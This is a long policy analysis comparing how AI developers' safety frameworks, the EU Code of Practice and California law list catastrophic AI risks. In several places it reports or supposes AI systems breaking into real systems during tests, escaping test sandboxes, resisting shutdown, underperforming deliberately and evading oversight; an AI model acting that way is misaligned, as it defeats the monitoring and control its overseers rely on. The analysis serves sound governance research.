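|---|---|
| Plausible | It can identify a causal pathway to severe harm |
| Measurable | It can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 |
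| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

Four of these describe the danger, while "measurable" describes the state of the science. Anthropic also considers how easily a capability can be measured. It is concerned about AI that could automate research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it tests only for AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". Its other reasons are that AI research probably suits the strengths of current models and that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats sooner.

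Critics can fairly object that such lists cover the risks that have tests, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its main list, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. That gives us reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't make the weapons less dangerous. OpenAI also gave a better reason, which is that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain and a language model does little to change that. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise the "selective assessment of commonly cited hazards" more generally in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*.

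OpenAI's answer is a second list, "Research Categories", of capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. These include nuclear capabilities and the ability to underperform deliberately in tests. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for them, and may later move them to the main list. Google also says it continues to look for other domains of severe risk. The developers could add that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

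This answer is reasonable up to a point, since a second list at least records what the developer cannot yet measure. But OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for the main list, so a model that becomes more capable in a research category does not trigger the same automatic requirement for safeguards. The developer therefore makes weaker commitments on the dangers it knows less about, where one might prefer more caution.

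Measurement only partly explains what gets left out. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a societal response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Google kept harmful manipulation on its list. The two companies had access to much the same science, so they presumably disagree about how bad the harm could be or whose job it is to prevent it.

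### Harm without a single threshold

OpenAI's fifth criterion raises another difficulty, since some serious harms may be neither sudden nor the result of a single attack. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event leads to extinction or an irreversible collapse, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller, connected disruptions build up over time. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulating harm can cross critical thresholds, but these depend on how much strain a society can take, so testing a model won't reveal them. For instance, fraud, false news and job losses might each be manageable, but together they could leave a country unable to cope with a crisis it would once have survived.

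Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in 2025 about what they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and every step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

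Threat modellers who look for an attacker, a pathway and a disaster are unlikely to find this kind of risk. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* makes a similar criticism of a model of existential risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Drawing on Kasirzadeh, Vredenburgh attributes the model's omissions to how many people in AI safety picture the causes of catastrophe, and argues that adding other mechanisms will require a more complicated model. The formula for added harm has the same limitation, because when a thousand firms replace their staff, there is no "attempt" to count or "success" to assign a probability to.

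Defenders of capability lists can reply that gradual disempowerment also depends on capability, since AI can't replace workers until it can do their jobs. Tests of autonomous work could therefore give some warning. This is true, but the warning would be vague, because the same model might do little harm if a hundred firms used it and a great deal if every firm did. Defenders can also reply that slow harms leave time to respond. That holds for harms people can undo, but if competition prevented any firm or country from giving up its AI systems, a slow change could be as permanent as a sudden one. Such a change could meet OpenAI's fifth criterion, which covers harms that are "instantaneous *or* irremediable", but it would more likely fail the criterion that a risk be "measurable".

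The most convincing reply is that, as with bias, developers and other institutions should handle different risks. Developers test a model to inform decisions about that model, such as whether to release it, while labour ministries are better placed than AI companies to track employment. But this only justifies using capability lists for such decisions, not treating them as a complete account of the risks.

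### Modelling the whole pathway

Several researchers have proposed to combine causes, capabilities and harms by describing the whole route from one to the other. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this in words and flowcharts. Each of Chin's six risks has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, these are a model with the relevant capability, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. Each risk also gets a description along seven dimensions. Two of them, intent and entity, are much like the MIT repository's codes of the same names. The other five are:

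- competency, whether the model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted;
- polarity, whether one agent or several are involved;
- linearity, whether the causes form a simple chain or interact;
- reach, whether the harm spreads beyond those taking part;
- order, whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one.

The scheme can include cases that capability lists leave out. It treats a wrong dose of medicine as a failure of competency, and a race between companies as a risk with several agents and interacting causes. Chin's six risks include a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden one. Some of the coding is questionable, since Chin describes the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as confined mainly to those directly involved, which is hardly true of a biological attack. The scheme also describes risks without giving their probabilities,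 so it helps people find places to intervene but not decide which risk is larger.

Wisakanto and colleagues estimate the size of risks by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed in the aerospace industry and use in nuclear power to calculate how likely a sequence of failures is to end in disaster. Assessors start from a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, trace how these could harm society, and record the evidence and assumptions for each estimate. Because there is little historical data, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of estimating precise probabilities. A software tool then combines the results into a report card. The bands for AI are likely to be much less certain than those for a power station, because an engineer can look up how often a valve fails, while a model's behaviour may change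 after retraining or in a new situation.

A more ambitious approach attaches numbers to each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with a scenario and estimates four figures for attackers with little or no help from AI: their number, their attempts per year, their chance of success with each tactic, and the damage they cause. Experts then estimate how these figures would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

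*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios and estimates that the best AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of them. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. If that is right, a developer who tests only how well a model can hack will underestimate the danger. However, the paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, which come largely from expert judgement about systems that are now out of date.

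Quantitative models take benchmark scores as inputs, so they work best for dangers that already have good benchmarks, such as hacking. Assessors who use broad bands can include a danger that has no test, but two teams may then put the same danger in different bands, with little evidence to show which is right.

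## What company safety frameworks list

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they have chosen to watch for. Each framework sets out which severe risks the company assesses and what it does when a model gains one of these abilities. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to write their own, and four more made the same promise later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

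### Seven frameworks compared

The first three rows of this table follow the companies' current documents: version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026). The other four rows follow METR, so they show the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

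| Company | Weapons | Hacking | AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological, with two thresholds | No | Yes | Yes, in high-stakes settings | No |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological as a research category | Yes | Yes, as "self-improvement" | Research categories only | No |
| Google | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one domain with AI research | Yes |
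| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Within "advanced autonomy" | Within "advanced autonomy" | No |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named |

All seven companies list chemical and biological weapons, and all but Anthropic list hacking. In METR's wider comparison, eleven of the twelve frameworks list chemical or biological weapons, six list AI research, and only Google's and NVIDIA's list manipulation. The companies borrow from each other, so their agreement on weapons is weaker evidence than if they had chosen their categories independently. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing categories.

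Hacking used to be on Anthropic's list. METR, which used version 2.2 of the policy, recorded "cyber operations" among the threats it covered. Under version 3.4, a model that helped criminals break into power grids would not cross any of the four thresholds through its hacking skill alone. Anthropic points out that the policy is only part of its safety work, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic has already found evidence that its own models broke into real systems during tests.

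Two companies may also use the same heading for different kinds of things. Most companies list abilities, whereas Meta starts from outcomes. One is the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it, such as a small group becoming able to carry out complex laboratory work reliably.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere and NVIDIA are also the only companies whose lists include unlawful discrimination, which covers the hiring tool that marks down women. The missing thresholds and the inclusion of discrimination may be connected, since a hiring tool can discriminate without crossing any capability threshold.

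### Additions, removals and mergers

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion and "model autonomy". In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and split autonomy into three categories. The first is self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI put self-improvement on its main list because it has its own tests and could make AI progress hard to track. The other two are long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and autonomous replication, which includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI made these two research categories because it considered its threat models for them less mature.

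Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company removed the category. OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" levels in the same revision, so persuasion would have triggered safeguards only at "high" had it stayed. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". The company still bans using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

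This defence is fair for what models could do in 2025. It is weaker for the "Critical" level in OpenAI's first framework, which Mowshowitz quotes in his criticism of the change. A model at that level could write something persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest, so it could surely cause severe harm, even by OpenAI's own definition.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. Google still calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

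In version 3.1 of its framework, Google merged misalignment, previously a separate and exploratory domain, with AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, suggests that Google did so because the two risks have similar threat models and call for similar safeguards. Misalignment no longer has its own heading, but Google attached firmer procedures to it. A new "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness requires periodic assessments once a model might be able to undermine human control. Google has a second tracked level for CBRN weapons. Both levels are meant to catch harm that is significant but not yet severe, though the reviewer complains that Google does not explain how it distinguishes significant harm from severe harm.

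Anthropic's list has changed too. Version 2.2 had thresholds for CBRN weapons in general, but version 3.4's mention only chemical and biological ones. Version 3.4 also has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which METR did not list among the threats in the older policy.

A larger change is in what Anthropic commits to do about the risks it lists. Under the earlier policy, the company promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues, perhaps rightly, that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Comparing only the categories in the two versions would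 not reveal this change.

OpenAI's list may be the next to change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework and said it needed a broader approach. It says it wants to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, which leaves open whether the categories will change. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model.

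### Voluntary and legal lists

OpenAI has a second list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. This list partly overlaps with the one in the Preparedness Framework. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

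| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with rules in California and the EU |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Main list | Listed, with tiers |
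| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed under CBRN, with no tiers of their own |
| Hacking | Main list | Listed, with tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Main list | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy, deception and evading oversight | Research categories | Part of loss of control, with provisional tiers |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Listed, without tiers |

The legal document's top two tiers for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons repeat the voluntary document's "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word. The documents differ much more in how much harm they count as severe. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be severe under the legal document but not under the voluntary one, unless it also did enormous economic damage.

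Manipulation, meanwhile, came back thirteen months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. So far the entry has little content. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for its other three legal categories, but says it is at an early stage with manipulation and describes no tiers. It argues that monitoring a model after release often suits this risk better than testing the model beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, because a hundred accounts posting the same story are easier to recognise than a single persuasive conversation. But without tiers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what level of manipulative skill the company would consider too high. (The document is a public summary, so the full version may contain more.)

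Anthropic also keeps two documents: the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. In the policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions, such as California's, to separate compliance frameworks. The GovAI reviewer, who argued earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate their frameworks, tentatively welcomes Google's decision to have only one.

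The companies have reasons for the separation. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the measures it considers most important, without expanding it to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI wants the freedom to use its own definitions of severe harm and to go beyond what the law requires. Fines may be another reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives companies an incentive to keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document.

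Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI had no category for manipulation. Readers of the legal document alone would not learn that OpenAI is supposed to halt development if a model reaches "Critical" hacking ability, until it has specified suitable safeguards. A single framework with the legal requirements marked in it would be longer but would avoid both problems.

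### Causes inside capability lists

Developers need to consider who or what might do the harm when they choose safeguards, so most of these lists also include causes, sometimes as headings and sometimes under other headings.

xAI and Naver use them as headings. According to METR, both divide their risks into misuse (xAI calls it "malicious use") and loss of control, much as Grey and Segerie separate misuse from misalignment. Google puts CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation under misuse, and has a second part for AI research and misalignment.

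How Google classifies a risk determines which uses of a model need safeguards. For misuse, Google requires its deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. It judges that existing measures, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to address misuse by its own employees. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company, such as letting a model build internal security systems. A misaligned model could do damage there even if no customer used it.

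Google also considers different evidence for each type of risk, which may include how often people have tried to misuse similar models for misuse, and the model's propensities for misalignment. If Google judges a model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous, it can accept the model without further safeguards even if it has reached the tracked level for stealth. So although the framework is built on capability thresholds, it relies partly on evidence about propensities.

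OpenAI considers causes only after a model has crossed a threshold. It then plans safeguards for two main causes of harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model. It might train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious activity, or give access only to people it trusts in order to stop malicious users. To guard against misalignment, it might limit the model's permissions or have people and other AI systems oversee the model's actions.

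OpenAI requires different safeguards for different capabilities. A model with "High" biological ability needs safeguards against misuse before its release, to stop people from using it to commit crimes. One with "High" hacking ability needs those too. It also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, to stop it from breaking into systems without being asked. OpenAI explains that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that limit all the other risks.

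Anthropic mixes the two kinds of sorting within its table. Its thresholds for weapons assume a human attacker. Its threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on affordances, since it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case about three possible culprits: outside users, including those backed by a powerful state; malicious insiders, including "the company's CEO"; and the AI models themselves. Google's framework has no comparable provision, although Google says it monitors for future risks from insider misuse.

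The frameworks give much less space to structural causes. Google lists structural risks among the ways automated AI research could lead to severe harm, and Anthropic is concerned that such research could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Both companies approach the problem through a model's ability to do research. Neither has a threshold for competition between companies, even though Anthropic cites that competition as the reason it rewrote its policy.

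### Scores for identifying risks

A company can choose sensible categories without explaining its choice. Working at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues looked for such explanations in twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria from a scheme that adapts practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it addresses the criterion with few details, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

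| Company | Overall score | Score for identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision found anywhere for each criterion. It would still score only 54%, partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that other industries took decades to reach. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than the low scores themselves, because at least one competitor has already made each of the commitments needed to close it.

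OpenAI scored 63% and Google 43% for classifying known risks, the two highest scores. Google was the only company to cover all four domains that the researchers suggested: hacking, CBRN weapons, manipulation and AI research. OpenAI still scored higher, apparently because it divides autonomy into finer categories. This suggests that a company can raise its score more by describing one domain in detail than by adding another.

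Reasons for leaving risks out were scarcer. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for justifying their exclusions. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including a risk, but complain that neither company explains why the excluded categories don't meet them. This complaint is fair for persuasion but less fair for nuclear weapons, because OpenAI does give reasons for moving those off its main list.

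Cohere's score of no more than 10% is puzzling, because the company gives a reason, though a debatable one, for leaving out some risks. It explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, arguing that studies of how likely these are to cause real harm have immature methods. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether commitments are present, not how good they are, but here they seem to have judged the quality of the argument as well.

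None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover entirely new kinds of risk. The lack of such a process matters more than another missing category would, because companies would use it to find the categories they lack. Companies did somewhat better at describing how known dangers could lead to harm. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and both publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. No company gave probabilities or severity scores for them.

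The scores warrant some caution. Anthropic's are based on version 2.2 of its policy, before the 2026 rewrite. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall with 24%. The comparison also covers only the twelve companies that had published a framework. It leaves out Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which had promised one in Seoul but not delivered it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had made no such promise.

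### Written commitments and actual practice

A list of categories shows which risks a company worries about, but not whether it assesses them well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having one. Other raters, who also consider published research and test results, reach different rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, although Meta scored slightly higher in the comparison of written frameworks.

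Companies can also fail to follow their frameworks, or rewrite them. xAI promised to share the results of its evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report describing the model and its tests. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

Sometimes the wording leaves so much to the company that outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is adequate. When it suspected that Astra had reached this level, it paused its largest planned training run but continued with smaller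 ones. Outsiders can't tell from the framework alone whether that counts as a halt.

OpenAI scored highest of the twelve companies for identifying risks, and its main list included hacking well before one of its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models only after the breach. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

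## What the EU Code of Practice and other rules list

A company can drop a category from its own safety framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion. It has less freedom under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice and published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the Code's part on systemic risks.

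Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

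### Four classifications in one appendix

Appendix 1 of the safety chapter contains four separate classifications.

| Part of Appendix 1 | Question it helps answer | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | What could suffer harm? | Public health; safety; public security; fundamental rights; society as a whole |
| Nature of the risk | Is the risk systemic? | 3 essential and 6 contributing characteristics |
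| Sources | What could give rise to it? | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors |
| Specified risks | What must every provider assess? | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

The five types of risk are very broad areas of harm. The drafters add examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and the concentration of power, which is largely a structural risk.

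A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. Six contributing characteristics make a risk more likely to count as systemic: it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage.

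The list of capabilities includes most of the nine that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, and adds general skills such as using tools and processing images. The propensities include discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, and poor coordination with other AI systems, which would cover the driving models that blocked the road for emergency vehicles. The third group includes the number of users and the "number, capacity, and motivation" of people who might misuse the model. These are roughly the N and q in the formula for added harm, so a provider who follows the appendix has to consider more than what the model can do.

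The four specified risks are of different kinds. CBRN and cyber offence are capability domains, while loss of control is an outcome, which the drafters trace to both capabilities such as self-replication and propensities such as power-seeking. Harmful manipulation is defined by both a capability and its targets. It covers only attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a chatbot that persuaded one pensioner to hand over her savings would not qualify.

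None of the four classifications sorts risks by intent. The CBRN category, for instance, covers both attacks and accidents. The European Commission's earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that measures might need to distinguish intentional from unintentional risks.

### Two tracks for finding risks

When providers identify systemic risks under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, they must always include the four specified risks. They must also look for others by listing risks that could be systemic, analysing the nature and sources of each, and deciding which ones their model poses.

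Once a provider has identified a risk, most of the remaining work is the same on both tracks. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The tracks differ mainly in how the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable.

| | The four specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have to assess it fully? | Always | Only if the provider identifies it as systemic |
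| Does it need measurable tiers based on capabilities? | Yes | Yes, unless tiers are unsuitable |
| Does the provider have to forecast when a model will pass the next tier? | Yes | Only if the risk has tiers |

A tier is much like a capability threshold in a company framework. At least one tier must exceed what the current model can do, so that the provider decides in advance which capabilities would worry it. For the forecast, a provider whose best model had reached the second of four hacking tiers would estimate when it would have a model at the third. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

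Capabilities are easier to forecast than most other sources of risk. Developers have years of data on how capabilities improve as models grow, but bias could get better or worse in the next model depending on the training data.

### Why the AI Act looks to the frontier

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is an odd use of "systemic", since a bank with ordinary software can bring down a financial system. But the restriction makes more sense alongside the rest of the Act, which regulates AI systems largely by what people use them for. Recruitment software, for instance, comes under the rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules are a poor fit for a model that thousands of businesses adapt for different purposes. If such a model has a new and dangerous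 ability, all those businesses get it from the same provider, which is best placed to test for it.

The restriction also limits the burden on companies. The chapter's drafters suggest giving testers at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which would be a lot to ask of every small company with a language model. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations.

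A model's capabilities are hard to judge before testing, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters warn that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years, many of them far behind the frontier. ALLAI worries instead that the threshold could miss dangerous models, since one trained with a tenth as much computing power could pose a systemic risk if someone adapted it to produce manipulative content at scale. Both could be right, because training computation is only loosely related to what a model can do. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability alone, which avoids both errors but gives companies no fixed number to check their models against.

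Defining dangerous capabilities by comparison with the best models has a deeper problem. If a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, it will help the amateur just as much after competitors overtake it, even though its capabilities may no longer match the frontier. The computing threshold partly guards against this, since the number of operations used to train a model doesn't fall when a better one comes out.

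### One risk outside the four

Discrimination is a good test of the second track because it clearly threatens fundamental rights but is not among the specified risks. Suppose thousands of employers use the same advanced model to shortlist job applicants, and the model marks down women.

The provider first lists possible risks. Discrimination should be on the list because the Code includes non-discrimination among its examples. The provider should also consult incident databases and what it knows from the use of similar models. These sources may well include complaints about hiring.

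Next it analyses the risk. Several of the listed sources apply. Discriminatory bias is a propensity, while the number of businesses using the model and a lack of human oversight are affordances. The risk also has some of the contributing characteristics. It grows with the model's reach, and a woman who misses out on her first job may never fully catch up.

The difficult question is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could argue that it isn't, because a small model from years ago could rank CVs with the same bias. But only a much more capable model could run the whole recruitment process for thousands of firms, reading applications, interviewing candidates and recommending whom to hire, so that an applicant faced the same bias at many employers. This counterargument applies only if employers trust the model to do all that, so the model's actual use matters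 as much as its test scores.

The provider makes this decision itself. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and a report on each model, so the regulator can question the reasoning. The public may never see that reasoning because, as CSET points out, providers only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

If the provider identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to set a limit. Tiers based on capability don't suit a propensity, so it could use another criterion, for instance that the model must shortlist equally qualified women at no less than 95% of the rate for men. If the model shortlisted 40% of the men, it would have to shortlist at least 38% of the women. An auditor could check this fairly easily. By contrast, OpenAI's published compliance document has no measurable tiers for manipulation,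 although the Code requires them.

If the provider decides that the risk isn't systemic, the rules for high-risk systems still apply to the recruitment software. The Code's rules on serious incidents may apply as well. A signatory that has good reason to suspect that its model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights must report it within 15 days. A signatory may therefore have to report discrimination even if nobody assessed the risk beforehand.

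### How the list changed

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Four were close to those in the final version, and the other two were the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had reduced the main list to four. The final text still lists automated research as a source of risk and as one way people could lose control of a model.

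The third draft divided risks into "Selected" and "Other" and put discrimination on the secondary "Other" list. ALLAI objected to this division, arguing that advanced models can threaten virtually all fundamental rights and that the draft treated such threats as secondary. In the final version, the drafters dropped the two labels and made risks to fundamental rights one of the five types that providers have to consider. ALLAI welcomed the change as an answer to its longstanding concerns.

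The change is real, but smaller than ALLAI's welcome suggests. Providers now have to look for risks to fundamental rights, whereas in the third draft they committed to "selecting" risks significant enough to assess further. But only the four specified risks are certain to receive a full assessment. In their defence, the drafters write that they faced "challenging legal constraints", and they want the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that reading, they could hardly have made every form of discrimination a specified risk, but they could still have included large-scale discrimination, as their first draft did.

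ALLAI also objects to how the drafters reached the final text. The European Commission received 427 submissions to its opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Towards the end, however, the drafters held several closed workshops with AI companies, and ALLAI believes that the final Code relies heavily on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing. The capability tiers partly support this view, since they closely resemble the companies' thresholds. But the Code also requires every signatory to assess manipulation, which few of the companies' frameworks included.

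ALLAI says no systemic risk can be acceptable, and sees no good reason to release a model that has shown it can ease the development of CBRN materials or evade human control. But a dangerous capability may add little risk if the model's safeguards work. ALLAI has a stronger case when it asks why companies should set the limits for risks that fall on everyone else. CSET replies in part that companies have to define their tiers in advance, so they can't simply move them when a release is due. They can revise their frameworks later, but have to record what they changed and why.

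### Applying the Code

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these obligations in August 2026, and it has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke out of tests. It also discusses the Code with the companies in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use models could add to tests before release.

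Such information should be particularly useful for assessing manipulation, which OpenAI also prefers to monitor after release. It could also improve the forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier, and the Code asks signatories to make their best efforts to gather evidence for these after release.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk clauses", which let a company change its safety approach if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little harm if the public already has access to one. In the formula for added harm, the competitor's model has already raised p₀, so the new one provides less uplift. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. It was right to be strict, because if every company measured its model against the least careful competitor's,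 each release could look harmless while the total danger kept growing.

The EU Code of Practice allows a provider to skip outside testing for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference, provided there are no other grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### California and New York

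American state laws rely more on numbers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

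- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore combines a degree of severity with a short list of pathways, and the pathways mix capabilities with causes. Whether hacking fits a pathway depends on who is in charge. An attack on a power grid doesn't clearly fit any of the three if a criminal directs a model through every step, but it fits the second if the criminal gives an agent the target and leaves it to work unsupervised. The hacking skill and the damage could be the same in both cases, and the EU's Code would count both as cyber offence if the attack was large and sophisticated enough.

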